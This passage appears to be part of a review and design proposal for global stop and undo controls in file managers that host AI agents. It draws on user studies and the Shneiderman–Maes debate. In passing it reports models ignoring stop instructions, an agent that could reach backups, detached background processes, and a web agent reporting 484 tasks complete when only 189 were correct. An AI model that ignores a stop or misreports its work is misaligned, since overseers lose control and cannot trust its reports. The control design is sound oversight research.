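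Yet people avoided more dark patterns when supervising the agent. Tang and colleagues write that supervision helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their detailed results show improvement in ten, no difference in four and worse results in two. Much of the improvement came from people ending the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them. This is good evidence for a stop control, because people could protect themselves without working out exactly what was wrong.

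However, the participants were watching recordings of the agent, so they could pause the video to think and lost nothing by ending a task. A live agent might have finished the harmful action before they reacted.

### Steering a spreadsheet agent step by step

*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) describes PISTA, a Microsoft Excel add-in that gives users a larger part in the work. PISTA is designed to pause whenever it changes data or formulas, or makes a choice that affects later steps. At each pause, it explains the step and shows the formula, along with the cells it reads from and writes to. The user can ask a question, correct the step or continue. If a correction affects later steps, PISTA redoes them as a new branch and keeps the original, so the user can switch between the two.

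Sixteen people each did one financial task with PISTA and another with a version that lacked these features, so it made all the changes at once and then summarized them.

PISTA users met 53% of the task's requirements on average, compared with 50% for users of the other agent, but the study is too small for this difference to be evidence of better work. PISTA users also noticed slightly more problems (2.12 per session, compared with 1.75) and sent fewer messages. The paper gives two averages for their messages, 3.18 and 2.19, both below the other agent's 4.00. Their messages were less than half as long because they could correct one step without describing the whole task again.

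PISTA's clearest advantage was how people felt about the work. They rated their control over the agent higher, and 12 of the 16 felt more ownership of the result. They could also explain in more detail what the agent had done, which would help someone who has to defend a budget in a meeting. But one participant felt less need to check carefully because they trusted PISTA more than the other agent, which is worrying when nearly half of the requirements are still unmet.

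Step-by-step control also seems to depend on undo. In an earlier trial with eight people, the agent paused at each step, but users couldn't go back. Five of them hesitated to make corrections because they couldn't predict what would happen to later steps, and participants complained that they couldn't reverse a step. After the researchers added branches, 15 of the 16 people in the main study used them, more than used any other feature the paper counted.

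### Showing the likely effects first

A preview can show the user what a change will affect before it is made. *Semantic Commit* (Vaithilingam, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a preview tool for lists of written information, such as the plan for a video game or an AI assistant's memory of its user. When someone adds an item, the tool highlights existing items that may conflict with it. The user can review these conflicts first or have the AI suggest changes immediately.

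Twelve people used this tool and ChatGPT's Canvas, an editor in which the AI can rewrite a document directly. Six always checked for conflicts before letting the AI change anything, and five started by asking for the changes. Participants felt more in control with the tool than with Canvas and didn't report a significantly higher workload, although they had to review each conflict themselves.

Canvas found no conflicts in 18 cases, and in half of them, people accepted the result without checking further. People who receive only a finished result can easily miss what is wrong with it. Eight times, Canvas replaced or heavily changed the document, and the researchers told participants to undo this by restoring an earlier version.

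The researchers didn't test the tool on files, but a file agent could offer something similar. Before renaming a budget spreadsheet, it could list the other spreadsheets that take figures from it. The list would need to be reasonably accurate. Vaithilingam and colleagues accepted more false alarms so that their tool would miss few conflicts, but a long list of false alarms could lead users back to approving everything by habit.

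### Does easy undo make people careless?

If people know they can reverse a mistake, they may pay less attention to preventing it. In the study by Salerno and colleagues, three interviewees said they paid less attention when the agent worked in a controlled environment such as a sandbox. In the survey, 82.2% of respondents were more likely to grant permission in such an environment. But another interviewee, who relied on backups and Git to recover from mistakes, was still cautious about deletions and preferred to do them personally.

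These are people's own accounts, and a sandbox limits damage instead of reversing it. None of the user studies above compared how careful people were with and without an undo button while keeping everything else the same, so they can't show how large the effect is.

An undo button may protect users better overall even if it makes them less careful about approvals. Suppose an agent asks before each of 100 mistaken deletions, and users refuse 14, roughly the rate in Anthropic's study. If having an undo button made users stop reading the prompts and approve every deletion, those 14 files would be deleted too. Users would still be better off if undo restored more than 14 of the 100 files, which it could easily do if the system saved a copy of each file and users noticed the loss in time.

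The same reasoning doesn't work for emails, because undo recovers none of them. The greater danger is that people get used to approving reversible changes and then approve an irreversible one out of habit. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts show whether and how an action can be rolled back, with stronger warnings when it can't.

### When to ask first and when to undo later

Waghmare and Sufi suggest a policy based on how recoverable an action is. Under this policy, an agent may make a change that can be undone exactly and then notify the user. It should ask before an action that needs compensation, unless the user has approved a budget in advance, and always ask before an action that is hard to recover from. It should never take an irreversible action on its own.

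Applied to everyday file work, the evidence on how people answer prompts suggests these defaults:

| Action | Default | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Moving, renaming or editing private files, with the old state saved | Undo later | Asking each time would train people to approve without reading |
| Deleting files to the recycle bin | Undo later, with a visible list | Users can restore the files, but only if they notice the deletion |
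| Reorganizing a whole folder | Ask once about the plan, then undo later | One question can cover hundreds of changes |
| Deleting permanently, or emptying the bin | Save a copy first; ask if that isn't possible | A tired user may approve the deletion |
| Running a script with unclear effects | Hold the changes for review | The command doesn't show which files will change |
| Sending, sharing or publishing | Ask first, showing the content and recipient | Undo can't make people forget what they have read |

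Some evidence supports asking users to approve a whole plan. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests that they read plans before answering. This doesn't prove that they catch more dangers in plans, since they may reject a plan simply because they want the work done differently.

For permanent deletions, agents should prefer saving a copy to prompting the user wherever possible, because a copy doesn't depend on the user's attention. A copy can't undo sending an email or sharing a file, so it makes sense to save most of the user's attention for those actions.

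## How could global stop and undo be built into a direct-manipulation interface?

A file manager already shows people their files and lets them reverse most of what they do by hand. A global stop and undo could extend this to an agent by marking on the files what the agent changed and letting the user reverse one, several or all of its changes. The design in this section is a proposal. Researchers have tested some of its parts, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

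### What an agent breaks

Shneiderman, in *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces*, gives three principles. The objects and actions of interest stay visible. People point at things or press labeled buttons instead of typing complex commands. Each operation is quick, small and reversible, and its effect is visible immediately. An agent weakens all three:

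| Principle | Filing by hand | Filing by agent | What the controls could restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible objects | The user sees each file and where it goes | Files change in folders that aren't open | Marks on changed files, and one list of all changes |
| Physical actions | One drag moves one file | One typed sentence starts 2,000 changes | One press that stops them all |
| Small, reversible steps with immediate results | The user sees a mistake and drags the file back | Hundreds of changes pile up before the user looks | Reversal of one file, one step or the whole job |

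People who file by hand know where their files are because they put them there. Stop and undo controls can't restore that knowledge after an agent has tidied a folder, so even a perfect undo button won't help them find last year's contract.

### Shneiderman against Maes

*Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) is a debate over whether people should delegate work to software at all. Pattie Maes, who led a research group on software agents at MIT, thought people would have to, because computers were getting more complex, users were less trained and everyone had more to keep track of. She compared an agent to a car mechanic. She didn't know exactly how the mechanic would fix her car, and didn't mind as long as it worked and saved her time.

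Ben Shneiderman objected to agents mainly because he thought people could take responsibility for results only if they understood and controlled the system. He also complained that designers paid too little attention to how users would supervise agents.

Maes and Shneiderman agreed on more than the title of their debate suggests. Maes said that agents complement direct manipulation, that users should be able to bypass them, and that users "must never feel out of control". Shneiderman accepted clever algorithms "below the table" if the interface above it stayed predictable. A file manager with an agent working behind it could satisfy both.

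Maes also limited her case to mistakes that do little harm, such as recommending the wrong web page, because she expected that agents would rarely be right every time. Deleting someone's files does much more harm. A reliable undo would make many file mistakes minor, so it would extend her argument to work she had left out.

Shneiderman came close to asking for both controls. He preferred tools that let people record and replay their own actions, and wanted these tools to include "halt and resume facilities" and an undo for unexpected damage. He also warned in the debate that people can't solve problems in an emergency and can only do what they have rehearsed. If he was right, a stop button should be in the same place for every agent, and harmless enough that people press it routinely.

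### A recoverable layer: TaskVM

*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes TaskVM, a prototype that comes close to what both debaters wanted. It sits between the user and an agent that operates apps by clicking and typing. For each item in a task, it shows the value the user wants, anything that must stay as it is, and what the app currently displays. For example, if a user postpones a briefing by a day, the calendar entry and the team announcement have to change while the flight booking stays the same. To keep the agent from certifying its own work, a separate call to the model checks new screenshots before TaskVM counts the task as done.

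TaskVM labels actions as reversible, compensatable or irreversible. Before a rollback, it shows which steps it can reverse and marks the effects it can't. A pause takes effect when the current step ends. If the user then changes the task, TaskVM gives the job a new number and discards any action the model was still preparing under the old one. This keeps a late reply from the model from continuing the old plan, but it can't recall an action that has already been sent.

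TaskVM met every requirement in 21 of 36 test tasks, compared with 18 for an agent working directly from screenshots and 17 for one that planned first. All three used the same OpenAI model, and the differences are too small to show that TaskVM works better. TaskVM took about 5.5 hours in total, compared with 2.5 and 1.9 hours for the others. It passed the check on pausing and stopping in all 36 tasks, but restored the earlier state in only four of the six where the researchers tested this. The other agents had no restore function. In a harder set of 18 tests, the only failure was also in restoring the earlier state.

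Yang and colleagues then had 37 people use both TaskVM and a chat interface. They replayed recorded runs, so the agent did the same things in both. The ratings are on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Measure | TaskVM | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Felt able to stop and redirect the agent | 5.68 | 4.43 |
| Felt able to correct mistakes | 5.49 | 4.59 |
| Trust | 5.54 | 4.36 |
| People who used rollback | 11 | 2 |
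| Successful interventions by the end of the task | 18 of 35 | 18 of 35 |
| Median time to intervene | 85.3 seconds | 65.7 seconds |

People used rollback 17 times in TaskVM, including 13 times in tasks where they hadn't been asked to undo anything. This is good evidence that people will use a visible undo control. They also felt more in control, but they didn't intervene more successfully, and the difference in time could be due to chance. Higher trust without better results could make people less careful.

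The success figures are also odd. Eighteen people succeeded only with TaskVM, 18 only with chat, one with neither, and nobody with both. Yang and colleagues attribute this to individual behavior, but such an even split seems more likely to come from which tasks people did in which interface. TaskVM also differed from the chat in many ways, so the study can't show how much the rollback contributed.

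Fourteen people came back to try TaskVM with a live model on their own tasks, and two of them asked for automatic restore points where failures were likely. Their favorable ratings are weak evidence about users in general, because those who returned had already found TaskVM much less work than chat, while the others had found little difference.

TaskVM checks results using screenshots, which can show a changed booking but not whether the airline has processed it. A file manager can check results more easily because it can read the disk directly.

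### A worked proposal: 2,000 files

Suppose a user asks an agent to sort a work folder of 2,000 files by client, delete duplicates and email an invoice to the bookkeeper. Before the agent starts, the file manager shows the plan:

> Sort 2,000 files in "Work"
> Move and rename files: you can undo this for 30 days
> Delete duplicates: files stay in a holding area for 30 days
> Email 1 invoice: **can't be undone**, you'll approve it first

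The user starts the job and later approves the email, which goes out at 10:31. At 10:42 the user notices that the agent is sorting by file type instead of by client, and presses Stop in the file manager's toolbar. The display changes at once:

> Stopping…
> 240 files changed, 1 in progress, 1,759 waiting
> The agent can't start any new changes

The harness first refuses all new tool calls and withdraws the agent's permission to write to the folder. It then stops the agent's other activity, such as background commands, helper agents and scheduled tasks. Withdrawing the permission protects the folder even if one of those programs has detached itself and keeps running.

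The file in progress is a large video being copied to another drive. The harness cancels the copy, deletes the partial file and leaves the original where it was. It has five seconds to do this. If it needs longer, it ends the copying program anyway and tells the user where the partial file is.

> Stopped at 10:42
> 240 files changed: 180 moved, 50 renamed, 10 in the holding area
> 1,760 files unchanged
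> Nothing still running, nothing scheduled
> 1 email sent
> Review changes | Undo all | Resume

The interface shows "Stopped" only after the harness has confirmed with the operating system that every program has ended, the queue is empty and the agent's account is no longer changing files. The model has no part in this check. If something is still running, the interface shows "Not fully stopped: 1 background command still running", with a button to end it. A user who pressed Stop on a phone while the laptop was offline would see "Stop sent, waiting for your laptop".

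### Changes on the files themselves

Two research tools already mark an AI's changes this way. *VibeJam* (2026) describes a web-programming platform that puts a dot on every file the AI has edited and lets the user accept or reject changes for one file or the whole project. *RECAP* (2026) describes a viewer for studying how students program with AI. The viewer puts badges on files that AI contributed to and shows human edits and agent actions in different colors on a timeline.

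In the proposed file manager, each changed file has a small mark and a line of text, such as "Moved by agent from Work/Old". A faint outline stays where the file used to be and links to its new location. Deleted duplicates also leave an outline, with a Restore button.

The user can also list all 240 changes. *AgentClick* (2026), which describes a browser-based tool for reviewing an agent's work, notes that a large set of changes is hard to read as one continuous stream. The list therefore groups the changes by step, for example "64 files moved into Spreadsheets", and the user can open a group to see the files.

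Myers suggests combining pointing with plain language, so that a user could select an area of the screen and describe what to pick within it. To undo an agent's changes, a user could draw a box around 50 files and type "only the invoices". The file manager would highlight the files it had selected, and the user could correct any wrong guesses by adding or removing files with a few clicks before undoing anything.

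### Undo all, except three

By noon the user has edited three of the files that the agent moved. The user then decides that the old arrangement was better and selects "Undo all":

> 237 files will return to their old names and places
> 3 files have changed since the agent moved them, so you'll decide about those
> 1 email can't be undone
> Undo 237 | Cancel

The file manager finds the three files by comparing each file's size and modification time with those it recorded just after the agent's change. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a similar check, in which the harness blocks an agent's edit if something else has changed the file since the agent last read it.

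The button is labeled "Undo 237" because "Undo all" would imply that every change can be reversed. The harness undoes changes from newest to oldest. If another file now has the old name of a file being restored, the harness leaves both files alone and adds the conflict to the questions for the user. It removes a folder that the agent created only if the folder is empty. It checks the result on disk before it reports that 237 files are back.

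The remaining three are a milder case of the conflict with later edits, because the agent only moved them. The harness can move them back with the user's edits intact, without using an old copy. It still asks, because the user may have a file open, or may have started working with it in its new place on purpose:

> You edited these 3 files after the agent moved them
> Put back with my edits | Leave where they are | Decide one by one

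Restoring old copies would erase those edits, as whole snapshots did in Waghmare and Sufi's file tests.

The email has its own entry:

> Sent at 10:31 to your bookkeeper, with 1 attachment
> Undo can't bring this back
> Open email | Write a follow-up

"Write a follow-up" opens a draft for the user to send. If the email had contained a link to the invoice instead of an attachment, undoing the move could break the link, so the file manager should warn the user first.

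The user can also reverse the undo if the new arrangement was better. The agent stays stopped, and the harness adds a note to the agent's conversation listing the restored files, as Planarian does.

### Five design rules

**The stop control sits outside the chat and works from every device.** In Munirathinam's tests, a stop enforced by the harness worked even with models that ignored instructions to stop. The evidence for making it work from every device comes from incidents, such as Yue having to run to her Mac mini to stop her agent.

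The agent's status should be outside the chat too. In *Sidekick* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 30 people did arithmetic while an agent filled in a spreadsheet and deliberately made mistakes. With chat alone, an average of 2.51 errors remained. With a small status window that changed color when the agent seemed to be failing, along with spoken summaries and replays, 1.31 remained, and people didn't spend more time watching. A text-only status window was hardly better than chat, at 2.32. One person said its unchanging color "made it seem everything was fine". A file manager's status display should therefore look clearly different when something is wrong.

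**The plan screen labels irreversible steps "can't be undone" before they run.** The students in Pochampally and colleagues' study wanted to confirm an email before it went out, and the tool in *AgentClick* requires this. The evidence for asking users to confirm is fairly strong, but the label is untested, and people might stop noticing it if every plan had one.

**Users can undo changes to one file, one step or a whole session.** Most of the Photoshop users whom Myers and colleagues asked expected selective undo to be useful, and PISTA's users relied on being able to go back a step. *Always-On Agents* found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works, and points out that a system can't reverse an action's consequences unless it recorded their connection to the action when the action ran. The system therefore needs to label each move, rename and deletion with its step and session as it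 happens.

**Standing settings sit beside both controls.** These are the global controls of guideline 17, such as which folders agents may enter. They belong there because a user who has just stopped an agent knows which setting they want to change. Feng and colleagues describe the user's rules as overriding any setting that lets an agent approve its own actions, and the file manager should give the user's rules the same priority. Myers proposes a slider for how much autonomy an agent has, which is easy to understand, but a single scale can't allow free renaming while forbidding all email. This rule has the least evidence of the five, since none of these studies tested where the settings should go.

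**The system states how long it keeps saved copies, and the agent can't delete them.** Under Waghmare and Sufi's rules, a system can count an action as restorable from a saved copy only if the system declares what it saves, how to restore it and how long it will keep it. The holding area belongs to a separate system account, so the agent can't empty it even with a shell command, whereas the agent at PocketOS could also access the backups.

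### Keyboard and screen-reader access

An audience member at the 1997 debate asked how direct manipulation would work for blind people. Shneiderman replied that it depends on spatial relationships and that blind users are often good at spatial processing. That skill may help someone move around a folder, but they would still need another way to learn that an agent has just rearranged it.

In *Morae*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) followed four blind or low-vision people who used a web agent for a week. The agent reported 484 tasks as complete, but only 189 were correct. Newer models would make fewer mistakes, but people who can't see the screen would still have trouble spotting the mistakes that remain. The participants asked for spoken or text updates during the work and an explicit confirmation at the end. Peng and colleagues suggest ending with a question such as "Page numbers added—accept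 or undo?"

The file manager needs a keyboard shortcut for Stop that works in any program. Esc would be a poor choice because people already use it to close menus and windows. A screen reader should announce "Stopping" at once and then "Stopped, 240 files changed". During the job it should announce progress only occasionally, because listening to 2,000 file names would be tedious. Every colored mark needs a text equivalent that the screen reader can read with the file name.

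Ctrl+Z should keep reversing the user's own last action. Otherwise, someone trying to take back a typing mistake could undo the agent's whole job. Undoing the agent's changes needs a separate command, which always shows the preview first. Myers expects that a natural-language interface available everywhere will help people with visual or physical disabilities. Such an interface suits undo, because the user can check the selected changes before the undo runs, but Stop should never depend on a model's interpretation.

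### Several agents and shared folders

If several agents are running, the main Stop button should stop all of them, because a user who sees files disappearing may not know which agent is responsible. The user can resume the harmless ones afterward. A list below the button lets the user stop just one agent. Each agent's job also has a number, as in TaskVM, and after a stop the harness rejects any action with the old number.

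Undo treats another agent's later change like a later edit by the user. If one agent moves a contract and a second agent renames it, undoing the move shouldn't silently discard the new name. The file manager can move the contract back and keep its new name, or prompt the user to decide.

Shared folders are harder, because a colleague may see the effects first and have no access to the agent. The design lets anyone who can edit a shared folder block agents from it until the folder's owner allows them back. This could annoy the agent's user, but a pause does less harm than losing a folder. Only the person who started the job or the folder's owner can undo it, and colleagues' changes count as later edits. When a colleague changes something while an agent is working, Yang and colleagues' TaskVM asks the user to choose between the two values, which would work here too.

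Undo can easily return a file to a shared folder, but it can't fully reverse the effects of moving it out. Colleagues may have lost access for an hour, missed a deadline or made their own copies. The plan should mark such moves beforehand.

### What it costs to keep copies

Making file sorting undoable takes almost no extra storage. To undo a move or a rename, the harness needs only the file's old name and location. At about one kilobyte per record, the records for all 2,000 files would take about two megabytes. Deleted duplicates take no extra space if the holding area is on the same disk, but they don't free any. Someone who asked the agent to make room on a full laptop won't get that space back for 30 days unless they empty the holding area themselves.

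Edits take much more disk space to make undoable, because the system has to copy each file first, as in Zhong and colleagues' YoloFS. If an agent rotated 2,000 photos of five megabytes each, the copies would take ten gigabytes. The file manager should estimate the space before the job starts. If there isn't enough, it can offer to keep the copies for less time, store them on another drive or run a smaller job. It should never silently delete the copies while still showing an undo button.

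A holding area on the same disk isn't a backup, because it fails when the disk does. It also keeps files that people may want gone, such as a passport scan. Users need a way to delete a file permanently, and the agent must not be able to use it.

### How a team could test it

A team should test the software first, on copies of realistic folders. *When Users Change Their Mind* interrupts each run after a set share of its steps, which makes long and short tasks comparable. A team could similarly press Stop after 10%, 50% and 90% of a job, while a background command, a helper agent or a transfer to another drive is running. It should record how long the last change takes to finish and whether any file changes after "Stopped" appears. It should also unplug the drive, fill the disk and disconnect the network.

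For undo, the team compares every file's contents, name, place and permissions with the original state, and separately checks that later edits have survived.

A few successful runs prove little. If a control never fails in *n* independent runs, its true failure rate is, with 95% confidence, below roughly

3 / *n*

After 30 stops without a failure, the true failure rate could therefore still be as high as about 10%, and it takes 300 to lower that limit to 1%. These limits apply only to conditions like those in the test.

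The team can then test the controls with people, planting errors as Chang and colleagues did. Participants work on something else while an agent sorts a folder and misfiles some of it. One group gets only a chat, and the other three also get the global stop, the undo, or both, which would separate the effects that the TaskVM study combined. The main measure should be how many files are wrong at the end, since people can feel in control without doing any better. Participants should include screen-reader users, and some participants should return a week later to look for a file, because many people would discover a mistake only then.

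The team should also ask everyone whether the email was undone. If many people say yes, the team needs to change the wording before anyone uses the design on real files.
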